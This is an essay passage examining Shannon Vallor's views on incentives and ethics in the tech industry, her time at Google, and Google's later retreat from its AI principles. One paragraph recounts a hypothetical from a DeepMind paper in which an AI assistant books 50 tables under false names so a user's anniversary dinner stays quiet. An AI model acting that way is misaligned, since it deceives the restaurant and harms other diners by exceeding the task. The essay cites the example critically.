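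Lange and colleagues had notes, interviews and some follow-up. Teams that wrote specific commitments into their project plans tended to keep paying attention to them, while workshops that ended in general discussion "typically left little trace". This supports Vallor's advice to build ethics into existing workflows, although the evidence is weak because the teams had volunteered and several of the researchers had helped to run the programme. Some participants were suspicious of the workshops because they had found earlier corporate ethics training abstract or impossible to apply. Lange and colleagues do not name that training, so it may be unrelated to the course based on Vallor's materials.

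Even good training may not help much if the employer does not support it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of 161 studies, lists uneven organisational support and limited training among the barriers practitioners still face. According to *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), AI ethics toolkits offer little guidance on handling power within organisations. Vallor's toolkit covers incentives more than that criticism would suggest, but most of its advice is for people with the authority to set them, so it is less useful to a junior engineer whose manager is pressing for a quick launch.

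## What Vallor has said about ethics in the technology industry

Vallor has given many interviews about ethics in the technology industry, but her remarks about Google in them are few, brief and mostly friendly. Most of her criticism concerns Silicon Valley or large technology companies in general, and she rarely says which parts come from her time at Google.

### Interviews during her time at Google

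Vallor had been at Google for six months when her interview with Kampfe appeared in January 2019. Kampfe asked how "we as a society" might balance the benefits of data analytics against the threats to privacy and autonomy. Vallor questioned the "we", saying that the people who benefit from data are often not the people it puts at risk, and that those at risk often have no say. She thought those at risk should arguably have "the loudest voice", and that others should benefit only with their consent.

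Under this demanding standard, a bank could not defend a credit-scoring system just by showing that it made loans cheaper for most customers. It would also need the agreement of the applicants whom the system might wrongly reject.

Vallor saw regulation as one way to give those people a voice, because well-informed regulators could consult them and the groups that represent them. But she warned of regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the industry they are meant to control. She also supported public criticism of careless companies, and said that people were increasingly living in a "digital surveillance state" that gathers information without their explicit consent. She named no company, but the criticism could easily apply to Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, much of which relies on data about users.

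She was gentler that November, when she told FutureScot that unfair AI is often unintended rather than a sign of bad attitudes among developers. She said members of more diverse teams could cover one another's "blind spots". After she left Google she talked much more about incentives, perhaps because she felt freer to do so or because she was answering different questions.

### Perverse incentives

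In her 2022 Carnegie Council interview, Vallor described two groups in Silicon Valley. One holds what she called a naive, almost religious vision of the future, in which colonising Mars or adopting Bitcoin solves humanity's problems. The other sees the problems clearly but works in a system of "perverse incentives" that rewards harmful behaviour in the short term. She said she had seen how hard it was for people with long-term aims to attract investment and support. She had lived in the San Francisco Bay Area for most of her life, and did not say whether she had seen this at Google.

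If incentives are the main cause, hiring better people will not be enough. "Society doesn't run on moral heroism," Vallor told Sherbini in *Has technological innovation lost the plot?* (2023). Resisting a bad system takes individual heroism, which a good system should not depend on. She gave privacy law as an example of a remedy that does not change the incentives. A company can follow every data protection rule and still make its money by extracting personal data, only a little more carefully. Policymakers then play "whack-a-mole" with each new harm.

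Her own proposals are meant to change what is profitable. In 2024 she told The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, that she supported the European Union's AI Act and the breakup of technology monopolies. She also suggested capping the legal liability of companies that could prove they had sound safety procedures and had not been negligent, while careless companies would owe more. She said fines of hundreds of millions were trivial compared with the profits from carrying on as before.

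The hardest problem for Vallor's position is that politicians have incentives too. A company rich enough to distort a market can probably also influence the people who write the market's rules, as her own warning about regulatory capture implies. She relies on public pressure to overcome this, and points to the movements for women's suffrage and civil rights. Those movements show that people can defeat entrenched interests, but both took decades.

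### Ethics or power

Vallor also told the Carnegie Council that AI principles, the lists of commitments that many companies and governments have published, focus largely on limiting harm. She argued that a company that only limits harm protects the existing idea of a good world without asking whether that idea could be better or who got to choose it. She said the sociologist Ruha Benjamin had made the point better than she had.

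Vallor was talking about AI principles in general. Google's 2018 list is a partial exception because its first objective was to benefit society, although Google could decide what counted as a benefit.

Her host, Wallach, asked whether companies had co-opted AI ethics, and whether ethics was too weak to deal with power. Vallor took up a criticism she attributed to Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI and its politics, that we need to talk about power, not ethics. Vallor replied that this hands the word "ethics" to the people who have "cynically stripped" it of its ability to criticise power. She argued that anyone who calls a company's power unjust is already using an ethical standard, and that without one there is no difference between legitimate and illegitimate power, only "might makes right". She traced the dispute to Plato's *Republic*, in which Thrasymachus claims that justice is whatever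 serves the strong.

Vallor is right that a critic of power needs ethics, but this doesn't show that a company needs more ethicists, which is closer to what the critics doubt. Someone could accept her whole argument and still think that antitrust lawyers or trade unions would do more good than a review committee. Crawford's position also seems milder than Vallor described, since Crawford told the Guardian in 2021 that ethics was necessary but not sufficient. Vallor granted much of this, saying that current ethical thinking lacks the right concepts for dealing with modern power, and that corporate interests have largely captured the institutions meant to restrain it.

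### What she has said about Google itself

Vallor's clearest public comment on Google's incentives is in her Herald interview. She said that she had worked at Google with people who were "very serious about ensuring AI is deployed responsibly", but that the corporation's incentives did not always match what they were trying to achieve. She said that some of the best people she had ever worked with were there, and that "many of them have since left the company, as have I."

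Here she applied her argument about the industry to Google, where she worked. But she gave no example of a project on which the incentives prevailed, and did not say why her colleagues had left.

According to the article, Vallor also sees no real difference between the big technology companies and thinks they all pursue short-term profit and exploit gaps in regulation. That includes Google by implication, but her criticism is of the whole industry, and she could have reached it without working there.

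In December 2024, the science magazine Nautilus described Vallor as "speaking warmly of her time at Google." In the same interview, she said that Silicon Valley's culture had features of a religion, including beliefs that no evidence could change. She recalled telling a leader in artificial general intelligence that justice has no mathematical solution, because people's values and interests conflict and no single scale can measure them all. He replied, "I think that just means you're bad at math." She did not name him or his employer, so the story is not evidence about Google.

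The interview was about her second book, *The AI Mirror*, published that year. Vallor argues that today's AI is a mirror rather than a mind, because it reflects the human writing, images and decisions it is trained on, including their prejudices, but has no experience of its own. Her argument is about experience, so more capable AI would not by itself refute it. She worries that companies encourage people to think of AI as a superior mind that nobody can steer. People who believe this are less likely to demand a say in how companies build and use it.

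### Writing with Google DeepMind

Vallor has continued to work with Google's researchers. In April 2024 Google DeepMind published *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a paper of about 200 pages on AI that carries out tasks for a user with little supervision. She was one of its 57 authors, who came from several parts of Google and from universities and a think tank.

She discussed it with her co-author Iason Gabriel, a DeepMind ethics researcher, in an interview by Hendrix in *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants* (2024). In one of her examples, a user asks an assistant to book a quiet restaurant for an anniversary, and the assistant makes 50 more bookings under false names to keep the tables around the couple empty. The user gets what they asked for, but this harms the restaurant and everyone else who wanted a table. Vallor objected, as she had in 2019, that the benefits and harms fall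 on different people.

She and Gabriel also worked on a chapter about appropriate relationships between people and AI assistants. It proposes judging these relationships by four values: benefit, human flourishing, autonomy and care. These values can conflict. An AI companion might relieve someone's loneliness, which is a benefit, but make them less able to form friendships, which harms their flourishing.

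The paper is unusually frank for a company publication. It warns that an assistant may favour its developer over its user or over society. It also says developers may need to accept wider duties than private companies usually do, since companies' duties are often largely to their shareholders. DeepMind published this recommendation, but following it would be much harder.

Vallor told Hendrix that commercial incentives in AI were "misaligned with the outcomes that we're seeking". She had used the word "incentives" as often as she could when she testified to a US Senate committee in 2023. She suggested that AI companies must be noticing a public backlash, but added that she was not a Google employee and could not speak for the company. She also said that organisations' commitment to responsible AI had "waxed and waned", but did not name any of them.

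### The study of "ethics owners"

In 2019, Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd published *Owning Ethics*, a study that helps to test Vallor's account. They interviewed people in Silicon Valley whose job was to handle ethics inside a technology company, and called them "ethics owners". Vallor had roughly this kind of job at Google.

The study identified three beliefs that shape the work of ethics owners. Meritocracy is the belief that talented technical people are the best judges of what to build. Technological solutionism is the belief that better technology can fix social problems. Market fundamentalism is the belief that companies can do only as much ethics as the market will allow. Ethics owners have to make their case in these terms, so they may recommend a technical fix or a checklist when the real question is whether to build the product at all.

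The third belief closely matches what Vallor says about incentives. The other two are more like the culture she described to Nautilus, and they would not disappear if a new law changed what was profitable. An engineer who thinks fairness is a mathematical problem would probably still think so. The study therefore supports Vallor's view that sincere people work under real constraints, but it suggests that her emphasis on incentives leaves out part of the explanation. Because it relies on interviews, it can show how people understood their jobs but not what their companies would have done under different incentives.

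### Events at Google since 2020

If Vallor is right, Google's ethical commitments should be weakest where they cost the company most. Several events since she left fit this prediction, some better than others.

In December 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led a Google research team on ethical AI, lost her job. She had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it, and she set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the paper ignored too much relevant work. MIT Technology Review (2020) published Gebru's account that month, and Google declined to comment on it.

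Language models were already important to Google's business, so the company had a commercial reason to dislike the paper. But the dispute was also about how Google reviewed research and how managers had treated Gebru, and outsiders can't easily separate these causes. Vallor did not mention the case in her Carnegie Council, Herald or Nautilus interviews.

In early 2024 WIRED reported that Google had split up the Responsible Innovation team, which Vallor had joined in 2018, and moved much of it into trust and safety. Google said the change would strengthen the work and extend it across the company. It could, since a larger department may have more staff and influence. The reorganization is weaker evidence for Vallor's argument than the change that followed a year later.

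In February 2025 Google removed its list of applications it would not pursue, which included weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reports that a spokesperson responded to questions by sharing a company blog post, which argued that democracies should lead in AI development, guided by values such as freedom and equality. That is a reason to work with democratic governments, including their armed forces, but a much weaker explanation for dropping a promise not to build surveillance tools that break international norms.

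Google still mentions human rights, and now promises to use due diligence to align its work with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, called this wording "almost meaningless". VentureBeat reported that Google had replaced its old refusals with language about mitigating "unintended or harmful outcomes". Vallor had complained in 2022 that AI principles were mostly about limiting harm, and Google has since removed the firmest limits from its own.

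Tracy Frey, a critic who had sat on both of Google Cloud's review committees and knew the old principles particularly well, wrote on Bluesky that it was now "no holds barred". She said Google had "really stood alone" in how clearly it had stated what it would build.

Vallor does not appear to have commented publicly on the change. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Looking into the AI Mirror with Professor Shannon Vallor* reports that she lectured at Santa Clara that April on what AI could do for human flourishing. In May she debated Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, on whether AI makes people more or less human, according to the blog New Savanna (2025).

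Military work caused conflict again in 2026, when Google signed an AI deal with the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal internally, described the dispute in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. He says senior managers insisted that Google would not give in to government pressure, and then the company quietly signed. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, said Google's principles "haven't changed". Turner replied that Google could work with Western democracies without accepting every demand from President Trump.

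Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from DeepMind in October over the company's military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She later spoke to Breese about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government (Breese, 2026, *‘Nice face of the devil’*). Breese reported that her resignation had led Google to reverse its position on silencing former staff. It is unclear whether the reversal affects people who left as long ago as Vallor.

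Staff protests helped to end Google's work on Project Maven in 2018, but in 2026 Google signed despite opposition from some of its own researchers. Vallor's account can explain both outcomes, since she counts political pressure among the incentives, and by 2026 the government was pushing hard in the other direction. That flexibility also makes her account difficult to disprove. Even Cloud's refusal of credit-scoring deals, which seems to count against it, could reflect a fear of bad publicity. Her claim is more useful as a warning about which promises are fragile than for predicting particular decisions.

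### Ethics washing and the case for working inside

Ethics washing is when a company uses talk of ethics to improve its image or avoid regulation without changing what it does. Wallach described something similar to Vallor when he spoke of corporations "whitewashing" ethics. She agreed that this was a real problem but did not accuse Google of it.

The simple version of the charge is too strong for Google, which did turn down business. A more persuasive version does not depend on anyone's motives. Google's ethicists may have been sincere and useful, and the company could still benefit from their reputations while keeping the power to drop its promises whenever they became expensive, as it did in 2025. Vallor's preference for regulation makes particular sense here, because a company can't repeal a law the way it can change its own published promises.

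The best argument for working inside the industry is the knowledge it provides. Gabriel told Hendrix that developers are in a privileged position because they know early what a technology might look like, and that this gives them a responsibility to think through its effects. Vallor told the University of Edinburgh that people who want to influence technology must understand the "motives and incentives and organisational cultures" behind it, which she said she learned about at Google. Her later criticism of the industry may therefore be one benefit of her time there, although that was presumably not why Google employed her.

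Vallor also had an advantage over ordinary employees because she kept her professorship and could leave Google without losing her career. Google DeepMind still hires philosophers on what look like similar terms. The profile of Shevlin (2026), who works there on machine minds and human flourishing, also lists a post at Cambridge. A second income makes it easier for an adviser to disagree with an employer, but it does not give the adviser power to stop a project.

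A newer criticism is that even when a company keeps its promises, the public still depends on its executives' judgement if they decide where the limits lie. Dobrygowski (2026), in *Silicon Valley's Moral Posturing Is an AI Power Play*, discussed Anthropic, an AI company that was in litigation with the US government after insisting on safeguards against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. It is hard to call a stand with such consequences ethics washing, but the criticism still applies. Vallor expressed a similar concern to Hendrix in 2024, when she said she wanted decision-making power shared more widely, so that people have "a say" as well as a voice.

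She also wanted AI development to become more like medicine. Doctors generally see ethics committees as part of their work, and tend to think that a colleague who evades the rules doesn't belong in the profession. She did not think AI developers could simply copy the medical model, partly because AI has more complicated supply chains. But shared professional standards would help with a problem that Turner and Liguori both faced. An engineer who objects to a project could appeal to rules that other employers also recognise, and might not have to resign to make the point.
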